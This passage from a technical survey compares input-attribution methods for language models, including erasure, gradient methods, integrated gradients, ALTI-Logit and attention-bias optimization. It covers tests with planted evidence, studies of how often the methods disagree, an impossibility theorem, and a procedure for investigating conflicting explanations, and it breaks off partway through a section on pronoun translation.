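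An error also counts as removed if the model switches to a different wrong token, so the 100% does not mean that the model went on to solve every task. The comparison does not include a random ranking, so it does not show how often masking two arbitrary tokens would also remove the error. Tan and colleagues' main analysis covers only failures in which they could identify one wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on track. These made up 17% to 41% of all failures, depending on the benchmark.

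### Training models on incomplete text

Researchers have also suggested dealing with unnatural inputs by retraining or fine-tuning the model on partly erased texts before testing it. This takes extra computation, and the results then apply to the retrained model, which may rely on different tokens than the original model does.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead include erasure in training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by a mask token. The model therefore learns to handle positions that carry no information, so replacing a token with the mask token erases it.

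Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The model must have been trained on the kind of change used in the test (validity), and the scores must predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance (agreement). If a score predicts that masking a token will lower the logit by 2 and the logit falls by 1.8, the error is 0.2.

Training the model on masked texts answers the objection about unnatural inputs, at least for masking. Erasure still has an advantage in a masking test, but that matters less if the question is how this model behaves when a token is missing, because erasure now measures exactly that. Masking one token at a time can still miss redundant evidence.

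Steerling-8B's token scores come from integrated gradients with the mask embedding as the baseline. Because training replaces whole tokens, the model was trained on only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, not on the whole path as Madsen and colleagues write. Masked training therefore supports erasure more directly than it supports integrated gradients.

The published measurements test the model's internal concepts, such as whether it detects the right topics in a text. They include neither a removal test of the token scores nor a test with planted answers, so they don't establish how faithful those scores are. The approach also works only on a model trained this way, so it can't be used to validate erasure on GPT-2 or Llama as released. The loss in performance seems moderate, since Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open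 models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

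## Testing attributions on tasks where the decisive input is known

Removal tests have no known correct attribution to compare a method's results against. Researchers can create one by writing a prompt in which only one part can determine the correct answer. They confirm that the model answers correctly, then check whether the attribution method ranks that part first.

### One example that settles the rule

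Mengyu Ye and colleagues used this design in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025). Their few-shot prompts give the model several solved examples before the question. One prompt contains the examples "aa → aaaa", "hh → hhhh" and "vvv → vvvvv", followed by the question "i →". Adding two letters and doubling the number of letters both fit the first two examples, but only adding two fits the third. The correct answer is therefore "iii", and the foil is "ii". An attribution method should rank the "vvv" example, the key example, above the others.

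Five of the tasks have this structure:

| Task | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Copy the letter at a fixed position | Copy the letter that differs from the rest |
| Add-or-Multiply | Add a fixed number of letters | Multiply the number of letters |
| Verb-Object | "True" if the verb is "like" | "True" if the object is a city |
| Tense-Article | "True" if the verb ends in "-ing" | "True" if the first word is "The" |
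| Pos-Title | "True" if there is an adjective | "True" if the sentence is in title case |

The sixth, Associative-Recall, only requires the model to look up a pair such as "g → 3" in the prompt.

Ye and colleagues wrote 360 questions for each task. In the five tasks with two rules, each rule was correct half the time. They tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models on each task, using different letters and words from those in the test, and left out questions that a model got wrong. Without examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned models did no better than guessing, so they had not learned to answer from the question alone.

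The researchers scored each example by adding up its tokens' scores. For erasure, they blocked attention to the whole example in every layer. They counted how often the key example ranked first, and also how often it ranked in the top two, because the model has to compare it with at least one other example to work out the rule. With ten examples in the prompt, a random ranking puts the key example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

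Erasure generally did best. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly due to the test design, because the prompt no longer determines the answer once the key example is removed. Among the gradient methods, gradient norm usually did best, especially when the top two counted, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Every method struggled with Verb-Object, Tense-Article and Pos-Title, and some often failed even on Associative-Recall.

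Integrated gradients may have failed because it averages gradients along a path from zero vectors to the real embeddings, and a prompt halfway along that path may no longer represent the same task. Using padding tokens as the baseline gave even lower accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. Integrated gradients was also the only one of the four methods that the researchers didn't run with a foil, but this probably doesn't explain its low scores, since the other three gave similar results with and without one.

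Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better on larger models, particularly on Linear-or-Distinct and Associative-Recall. But the model's answers got worse as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, while the gradient methods mostly held steady or improved on Gemma-2-2B. So a method that works on a small model or a short prompt may not be the best choice for a large model or a long prompt.

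### Why erasure missed the key example

Even erasure often failed to put the key example first. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the key example and recorded how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the correct answer:

| Task | Correct without it, rule A | Correct without it, rule B | Erasure ranks it first | Erasure ranks it in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
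| Add-or-Multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb-Object | 100% | 0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-Article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Pos-Title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

On Linear-or-Distinct, Gemma-2-2B fell back on copying the letter at a fixed position. It was therefore almost always right when that was the correct rule and almost always wrong when it wasn't. Some invented probabilities show what such a default does to the contrastive erasure score:

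| Situation | Target, full prompt | Target, without key example | Erasure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default rule is correct | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The default rule is wrong | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.94 |
| The model has no firm default | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The foil has the rest of the probability, so each score is twice the drop in the target's probability. An ambiguous example can easily score higher than 0.02.

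If a model always falls back on rule A, erasure should find the key example whenever rule B is correct and rank the examples roughly at random otherwise. It would put the key example first in about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55% of questions. The actual figures for the three tasks with a strong default are 50% to 56%.

Defaults do not explain all the differences in erasure's scores. Add-or-Multiply and Pos-Title both have a split of roughly two to one, yet erasure scored 92.2% on one and 51.1% on the other. This may be because the same split can arise in two ways. The model may spread its probability across answers on every question, as in the last row of the invented table, so that removing the key example always lowers the target's probability noticeably. Or it may put most of its probability on one answer to each question but apply different rules to different questions, in which case removing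 the key example has almost no effect on about half of them.

### Did erasure fail?

On one reading, erasure failed to identify the evidence. Gemma-2-2B solved 98% to 100% of these questions with the full prompt, including those where its default was wrong. It can't determine the correct rule without processing the key example, so it presumably processed that example every time. An explanation that leaves out the example misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

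On the other reading, erasure was right, because removing the example didn't change the output. The model may use the key example only to override its default. If the example agrees with the default, there is nothing to override, so a score near zero accurately describes the example's contribution.

Both readings are defensible because "the answer depends on the key example" can mean either that changing the example would change the answer or that deleting it would. If "vvv → vvvvv" became "vvv → vvvvvv", a model that solves both versions would have to switch from "iii" to "ii". Since nothing else in the prompt has changed, its answer depends on the example's content, even if it would have given the same answer without the example. An analyst who wants to test this dependence should replace the example instead of deleting it. Erasure correctly answers the narrower question of whether the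 model needed the example at all.

The same ambiguity arises when a document repeats something the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. The passage supports the model's answer, but its score may be close to zero because the model had already learned that fact.

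To test this, they compared a model's rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning it on text with the same knowledge. Their overlap measure gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. For Llama 3 8B, four attribution methods, including ContextCite, scored only 0.36 to 0.43. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank whatever the model already knows. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to find supporting evidence, but if they are meant to measure reliance, a passage should lose rank once the model no longer needs it.

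### A password in a long text

Few-shot prompts are short, and analysts often work with documents of thousands of tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), adapted the "needle in a haystack" test, which normally measures whether a model can find a fact in a long text. They inserted a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin" into unrelated prose and put a question about the password at the end. The name and the password are made up, so the model can't know the answer from training. After confirming that the model answered "Yin", they calculated a hit ratio:

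hit ratio = scores of the system prompt, the password sentence and the question ÷ scores of all tokens

They tested seven methods: gradient norm, gradient × input, attention rollout, AT2, TokenSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), AtMan (which alters the attention a token receives) and TDD (which reads predictions off the model's internal vectors). They did not test plain erasure or ALTI-Logit. These are the hit ratios in percent for six of the seven, along with their own method, attention-bias optimization:

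| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
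| Attention-bias optimization | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Even at 1,000 tokens, the existing methods gave almost 80% or more of the credit to text unrelated to the password, and at 10,000 tokens they gave it over 94%. A heatmap for AT2 shows much of this credit on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to distinguish tokens that stand out in the structure of attention from tokens that caused the output.

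Hit ratios decline with length partly because longer prompts contain more irrelevant text. About 75 tokens count as relevant in the Llama prompts, whatever their length. The hit ratios imply that AT2 gave a relevant token, on average, 3.3 times the score of an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 times at 4,000, so it separated the two slightly better in the longer prompt. Gradient × input did get worse on Llama, where its hit ratio fell below the one that equal scores for all tokens would give.

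A method can also rank the tokens perfectly and still have a low hit ratio. If "Yin" had fifty times the score of each of 3,999 other tokens, it would rank first but receive only 1.2% of the credit. And a method that gave all its credit to the system prompt would reach 100% without finding the password. The system prompt contains the first token, whose large attention weights may inflate the hit ratios of methods based on attention. The test is good for measuring how much credit goes to irrelevant text, which matters when an analyst reports shares of credit, but it is less useful for checking whether the top-ranked tokens are the right ones.

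### Optimizing attention biases

The idea for the new method came from prompts with three contradictory passwords, which the models tended to answer with the first. When Zhang and colleagues added a growing bias to the raw attention scores of the second password's sentence, the probability of that password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer switched.

Attention-bias optimization turns this into a way of scoring tokens. Each input token gets one bias, which applies in every head and layer. A bias of 0.69 doubles the token's attention weight relative to that of a token with no bias. An optimizer then adjusts all the biases over 50 to 200 steps to make this quantity as small as possible:

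−log(probability of the target) + λ × sum of sigmoid(bias)

The sigmoid function turns each bias into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the sum. A token therefore keeps a high bias only if attention to it makes the target more likely. The final biases are the attribution scores.

This method had by far the highest hit ratios, about twice those of AT2 at 1,000 tokens and almost three times at the longest lengths. When the password had several tokens, its hit ratio on Llama-2-7B at 1,000 tokens was still 38%, compared with 15% for AT2. In every case, most of the attribution still went to irrelevant text.

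A pruning test gives better evidence about rankings. Zhang and colleagues took questions that require combining facts from long documents, deleted the lowest-ranked tokens, and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly:

| Method | Half deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
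| Attention-bias optimization | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

With half of the text removed, all three methods performed about equally well. The new method was better only under heavy pruning. Gradient norm did far better than equal scores in this test, although its hit ratios in the password test were barely higher than those of equal scores. Its rankings evidently contain useful information that the hit ratio doesn't measure.

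Unlike the scores of most other methods, the biases measure whether more attention to a token would help the target, so a token that the model overlooked can have a high bias. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining students", and chose the misread words by hand. Adding a bias to those words corrected 45 of the answers.

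The formula also has no unique solution. Lowering every bias by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged but reduces the penalty, so the final biases depend on where the optimizer starts and when it stops. The starting values are random, and the researchers report that results vary between runs. The optimization also has to run again for each new prompt and target, so using the method on a large scale takes a lot of computation.

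### Evidence in ordinary text

In a task with a planted password, the model only has to copy the password from one place in the input. The evidence in ordinary text is often more spread out. A film review may be positive because of twenty mildly approving words, none of which should receive most of the credit. Methods that concentrate credit on a few tokens have an advantage on planted tasks, and attention-bias optimization includes a penalty designed to produce that concentration. A good result on a password therefore doesn't show that a method would divide credit correctly among the twenty words.

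When a document repeats a fact, erasure can miss every copy, because erasing one leaves the others in place. Trinh and colleagues use versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that can reveal this, based on the accuracy gained from the context. For Llama 3 8B, the passage that a method named TokenShapley ranked first preserved 46% of that gain by itself, but removing it reduced the gain by only 6%, as we would expect if other passages contained the same information. In a test with a single planted fact, the two measures would normally agree.

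Pramanik and colleagues used somewhat more ordinary text in 2,000 prompts, each joining part of a story to a science passage and a question about the science. In one, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves. Their measure subtracts the credit given to irrelevant text from the credit given to relevant text. Integrated gradients, ContextCite and attention rollout all scored below zero on four models. The sizes of the scores are unreliable, as noted earlier, but their signs suggest that these three methods gave the story more credit than the evidence.

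That result is weaker than it seems because the score counts every word of the story but only a few words of the science passage, so a method that gave every word equal credit would also score below zero. Many models can also say where photosynthesis takes place without reading the passage. The more a planted test resembles ordinary text, the harder it is to guarantee that the model used the planted evidence.

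The few-shot and password tests also leave out prompts that the model answered wrongly. This is necessary because a wrong answer gives no assurance that the model used the decisive part of the prompt. So neither test measures how well the methods explain errors, which analysts often want them to do.

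## What to do when gradient and perturbation methods disagree

Ferrando and colleagues used erasure, gradient norm, gradient × input and ALTI-Logit to explain why GPT-2 Small preferred "has" to "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". Only ALTI-Logit singled out "report", and the other three methods disagreed with one another. ALTI-Logit may still be wrong, since the model could have relied on the opening "A". The four results give an analyst one plausible explanation and three less plausible ones, but no direct evidence about which is faithful.

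### How often methods disagree

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values. DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, but it uses differences in the activity of the network's units. They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets, using DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and a recurrent network. Their measure was Kendall's tau, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. These are some results for film reviews:

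| Methods compared | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | Recurrent, IMDB | Recurrent, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A tau of 0.05 means that two methods order about 52.5% of token pairs the same way, barely more than chance. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet they hardly agreed on DistilBERT. Methods agreed much more on the recurrent network for film reviews, but agreement was lower for tasks that compare two sentences, where integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau between 0.25 and 0.50.

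Kendall's tau can exaggerate disagreement because it counts every pair of tokens, including pairs that barely matter. If two methods agree on the top three of 30 tokens and order the other 27 at random, tau averages only 0.19. In one film review that Neely and colleagues show, nearly all the methods highlight "technically", but the average tau is 0.01.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) also applied six methods to a recurrent network that sorts news by topic, and compared only the top 11 words from each, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. Gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, regardless of order. Two random rankings would share about 25%, and about 2% would have the same rank. The methods therefore agreed more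 than random rankings would, but too little for an analyst to treat them as interchangeable.

Over all words, rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP correlated at 0.90 when both scored the same marked regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, correlated at 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Scoring regions rather than pixels may explain part of this gap, although the methods differ too.

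### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable across methods.

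In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they had to choose, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

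Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, which Krishna and colleagues call arbitrary heuristics, and five had no way to resolve them. Together these two groups made up 86% of the fourteen. The other two participants used a measure such as faithfulness. The reasons participants gave have little to do with what the model computed, and choosing by intuition favors attributions that look plausible.

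### Preferences for positions and words

Some disagreement may come from a method's tendency to favour certain positions or words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, where no position should have helped predict the label. One dataset contained only periods and commas, and another contained shuffled punctuation marks. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times on each dataset and recorded which token each method ranked first in 1,000 test sequences.

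The table shows how far the positions of the top tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1:

| Method | BERT, periods and commas | ModernBERT, periods and commas | BERT, shuffled marks | ModernBERT, shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
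| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

On ModernBERT with periods and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. With shuffled marks, it had almost no position preference on the same type of model but strongly favoured particular marks (0.56 on the same scale). Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so these tests would not have revealed the biases.

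Kamp and colleagues attribute the biases mainly to the methods, because the data contained no useful signal. But a network trained on random labels still computes its output from the tokens, and that output may be most sensitive to the first one. In that case, the gradient would be faithful. Still, the methods gave very different results on the same networks, so the choice of method does affect which positions rank highest.

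Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognize texts about causes and effects, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each test text had three sentences, and the test included all six possible orders. For BERT, the methods tended to favour the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, Partition SHAP had a position bias of 0.11 in causal texts, while LIME's was only 0.01. So even when a model has learned its task well, two methods can differ in how much sentence order affects their top word.

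### When the output has levelled off

Gradient and perturbation methods can disagree even in a model with a single input. Suppose the output is min(1, a), where a = 2 and the baseline is 0. The output rises with a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at a = 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 × 2 | 0 |
| Erasure | min(1, 2) − min(1, 0) | 1 |
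| Integrated gradients | Average slope of 0.5 × distance of 2 | 1 |

The slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. All four scores are correct. Changing a from 2 to 1.9 doesn't affect the output, but removing a lowers it by 1.

Saturation of this kind also occurs in smooth functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example 1 − exp(−5a) at a = 1. Removing a by setting it to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient is only 0.034.

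Probabilities flatten near certainty. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this, but functions inside the model can also flatten. An MLP unit may stay near zero over a range of inputs, or an attention head may already give almost all its weight to one token.

### Other reasons for disagreement

Two methods can give different scores just because they use different baselines. If the output equals the input a, and a is 2, then a's score is 2 with a baseline of 0 but −1 with a baseline of 3. The same problem can arise with text when an analyst compares integrated gradients from a baseline of zero vectors with erasure that deletes a word, because the two methods represent a missing word differently.

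Two rankings can also disagree only because one uses signed scores and the other uses absolute values. In the earlier worked example, contrastive erasure gave "report" 1.39, "the" 0 and "Impressionists" −0.69. "Impressionists" ranks last by signed score but second by absolute value, and the rank correlation between the two orderings is only 0.5. A gradient ranking can also change depending on whether each embedding's gradient is reduced to its norm or to its dot product with the embedding.

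Interactions between tokens can also make the methods disagree. When either of two tokens is enough to produce the output, erasure and gradient × input can miss both, while integrated gradients attributes the output to both.

Unnatural inputs also cause disagreement, since erasure and integrated gradients use them and a plain gradient does not. Perturbation methods can also contradict one another. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) explained a network that detects floods in radar images, and found that the apparent importance of a region depended on the size and shape of the patches they altered and on what they put in their place. Different ways of removing a word from a text could conflict in the same way.

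ALTI-Logit and erasure can also differ because only erasure lets the attention weights change. Suppose a head gives half its attention weight to each of two tokens, and either token would add 2 logits if it had all the weight. Together they add 2 logits, so, ignoring mixing, ALTI-Logit credits each with 1. If an analyst blocks attention to one token, the other gets all the weight and still adds 2 logits, so erasure gives the blocked token a score of zero.

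If the blocked token had contributed nothing, blocking it would instead raise the total from 1 to 2, because the other token would get all the weight. ALTI-Logit would give the blocked token a score of zero, while erasure would give it −1 because it had drawn attention away from useful information.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Integrated gradients finds the effect that the gradient misses in min(1, a), so it may seem the safer choice. But for questions about small changes to the input, it can be the less reliable one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for all methods with two properties:

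- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. In a model with only one feature, completeness fixes the score: it must equal the change in output from the baseline. Take two such models, with a = 1 and a baseline of 0:

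| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3a − 2a² | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both models get a score of 1, but slightly increasing a raises the output of one and lowers that of the other. So a positive score doesn't mean that increasing a feature increases the output. The gradient does distinguish the two models.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition.

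For any two ways the output might respond to a feature within the range, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model for each that gives the feature the same score. An analyst who sees only the scores can't tell these models apart. In the worst case, any rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the scores satisfies:

rate of correct detections ≤ rate of false alarms

Random guessing achieves equality, so the scores do not guarantee a better result than guessing, for example when an analyst wants to know whether the output depends on a feature at all within the range.

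This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained model might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of one-feature models with random coefficients, the sign of the score contradicted the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effects of these changes about as well as random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

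The experiments did not include text. The theorem assumes continuous features, like those of embeddings, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. They also extend the theorem to groups of features, such as the numbers in one embedding.

The theorem concerns what an analyst can infer from one method's scores. It does not imply that integrated gradients divides the change from the baseline incorrectly, or that different methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves separately that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

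Gradient norm, erasure and ALTI-Logit are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, but that does not mean they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but it can fail for larger ones.

What remains possible is to make the change in question and run the model. Suppose the output is 0 at the current value of a feature and can't change faster than the feature does. An analyst wants to know whether the output reaches 0.01 anywhere as the feature increases by up to 0.05. Bilodeau and colleagues give this formula for the chance of detecting such an effect with n random tests:

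1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05)ⁿ

Five tests give a 92% chance of detection, with no false alarms. A similar guarantee for ten features that can all change together takes roughly 20,000 tests. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few disputed tokens but not for every combination of tokens in a long prompt.

### Different questions, different answers

A common reply to the disagreement studies is that methods need not agree if they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of missing features, a baseline, a path and a set of perturbations. By this standard, most published comparisons reveal little about the models, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different quantities.

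In a linear model, gradient × input, erasure with zero vectors and integrated gradients from zero all give the same scores. If they disagree, the model must be nonlinear in that region. For example, in min(1, a), a gap between gradient × input and erasure is evidence that the output has levelled off. Disagreement can therefore be useful to an analyst who knows how the methods are related.

The reply also doesn't help users decide which answer they need. "Why did the model write 'has'?" could mean any of these questions:

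| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Would a small change to this token's embedding matter? | Gradient norm |
| Would the output change if this token were missing? | Erasure |
| How much of the change from a baseline belongs to this token? | Integrated gradients |
| How much did attention carry from this token to the logit? | ALTI-Logit |
| Would another word here change the output? | Replacing the word |

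Someone deciding whether to cut a paragraph from a prompt needs to know how the output changes without it, and someone checking whether a model treats men and women differently needs to know how it changes when "he" is replaced with "she". A large gradient for "he" is a reason to try that replacement, but it does not predict the result.

### Why averaging or voting does not help

The average of several methods' scores may not match the effect that any of them measures. For example, in min(1, a) with a > 1, a small change in a has no effect and removing a has an effect of 1, but the average of gradient × input and erasure is 0.5.

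The result of a majority vote depends on which methods are included. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, so including both counts the same approach twice. On the Impressionists sentence, three of the four methods missed "report", so a vote would reject it even if the model relied on it.

Methods can also agree for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, such as sharing a baseline or responding to the same unnatural input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement as something developers can adjust during training. A model trained this way could produce matching explanations that are no more faithful to its computation than before.

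Kamp and colleagues found some evidence for relying on consensus. In their artificial tests, the method that differed most from the others had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest word bias in four. An outlier therefore deserves extra scrutiny. But when most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from them will usually be far from an even spread too. And the methods closest to the others were not consistently the least biased.

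Neely and colleagues likewise reject agreement between methods as a test of validity. They suggest trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match their intuition for the task. This can help choose a readable explanation, but it tests whether the explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model.

### A procedure for investigating disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose checking the output, the unit, the baseline and the approximation error before concluding that two methods really disagree. Adding tests of the model's behaviour gives this procedure:

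1. Explain the same output with each method, using the same foil, units and treatment of signs. Match the baselines where possible. For methods that use sampling or integration steps, increase the number until the ranking stabilizes. In min(1, a), for example, five steps give integrated gradients a score of 0.8 instead of 1.
2. Compare each method with random rankings. Check whether two methods share more top tokens than chance would produce, and whether each beats random choice in a removal test on similar texts. Sarpong and Commey also recommend replacing the model's weights with random ones. If the scores barely change, they reveal little about what the model learned.
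3. Erase the disputed tokens separately and together to find out whether they are redundant.
4. Replace the disputed tokens with natural alternatives that change one property at a time, and measure how the output changes.
5. Report the results of these tests together with any disagreement that remains.

The pattern of disagreement can help to choose the next test:

| Pattern | Possible reason | Useful test |
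|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input is low, integrated gradients and erasure are high | The output has levelled off | Try both small and large changes in meaning |
| Gradient norm is high, erasure is low | The output responds to changes other than removal | Replace the token with a different word |
| ALTI-Logit is high, erasure is low | Another token makes up for the missing one | Erase both tokens |
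| ALTI-Logit is low, erasure is high | The token steers attention, or removing it damages the text | Replace the token and keep the grammar intact |

In the Impressionists sentence, simply changing "report" to "reports" would produce "A reports", so it's better to change "A" to "The" first. Suppose the tests give these invented results:

| Text | Logit of "has" minus logit of "have" |
|---|---|
| A report about the Impressionists | 1.4 |
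| The report about the Impressionists | 1.2 |
| The reports about the Impressionists | −2.5 |
| A report about the museum | 2.0 |

Changing "A" to "The" lowers the lead of "has" by only 0.2 logits, while changing "report" to "reports" lowers it by another 3.7 and reverses the preference. This would be strong evidence that the model uses the noun's number when the determiner is "The". The last row suggests that "Impressionists" favours "have", although "museum" and "Impressionists" also differ in meaning. Testing several similar replacements would show whether the effect comes from the plural or from the particular word.

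These results would be evidence against an explanation in which "report" plays no role in the choice of verb. They wouldn't prove ALTI-Logit's scores correct, because a replacement measures the effect of changing a word, while ALTI-Logit divides up part of the original logit. They also wouldn't show how much the model relies on "report" when "A" already signals a singular subject. If the methods still disagree about that, the analyst should report the replacement results, give each method's ranking with its settings, and say that the division of credit between "A" and "report" is unresolved.

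## Measuring reliance on context: pronouns in document translation

A translation model sometimes needs an earlier sentence to choose a pronoun. Suppose a text mentions an amusement park and continues, "It was closed for the season." German has three words for "it", and the choice depends on the grammatical gender of the antecedent, the noun that the pronoun refers to. The German word for amusement park, "Vergnügungspark", is masculine, so the right pronoun is "er" rather than "sie" or "es". *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2025) uses attribution scores to measure how much language models draw on the antecedent. It also tests the models' behaviour, so we can compare the two kinds of evidence.

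### The task and the models

The examples come from ContraPro, a test set for ambiguous pronouns. Its German part has 4,000 examples for each of "er", "sie" and "es". Its French part has 14,000 examples in which "it" or "they" is translated as "il", "elle", "ils" or "elles". Software that links pronouns to nouns marked the antecedent in each example.

For the attribution analysis, Mohammed and Niculae used 2,000 examples, each with two sentences of context. They studied five models: Llama-2 7B, three models made by training Llama-2 further for translation (TowerBase 7B, TowerInstruct 7B and ALMA 7B), and EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, which a separate project trained from scratch. They made each model produce the correct pronoun, even where it would have chosen another, and scored how much each input token contributed to that pronoun. Because explanation methods often disagree, they computed the scores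 with both ALTI-Logit and input erasure.

### Attribution percentage

To compare models, they turned the scores into an attribution percentage:

attribution percentage = sum of scores on the chosen tokens ÷ sum of all scores × 100

The chosen tokens can be the antecedent or the whole context. ALTI-Logit and erasure both produce negative scores, and the percentage depends heavily on what the analyst does with them. If three tokens have scores of +3, −2 and +1, the first token's share can take three values:

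| Treatment of signs | Calculation | Share of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Drop negative scores | 3 ÷ (3 + 1) | 75% |
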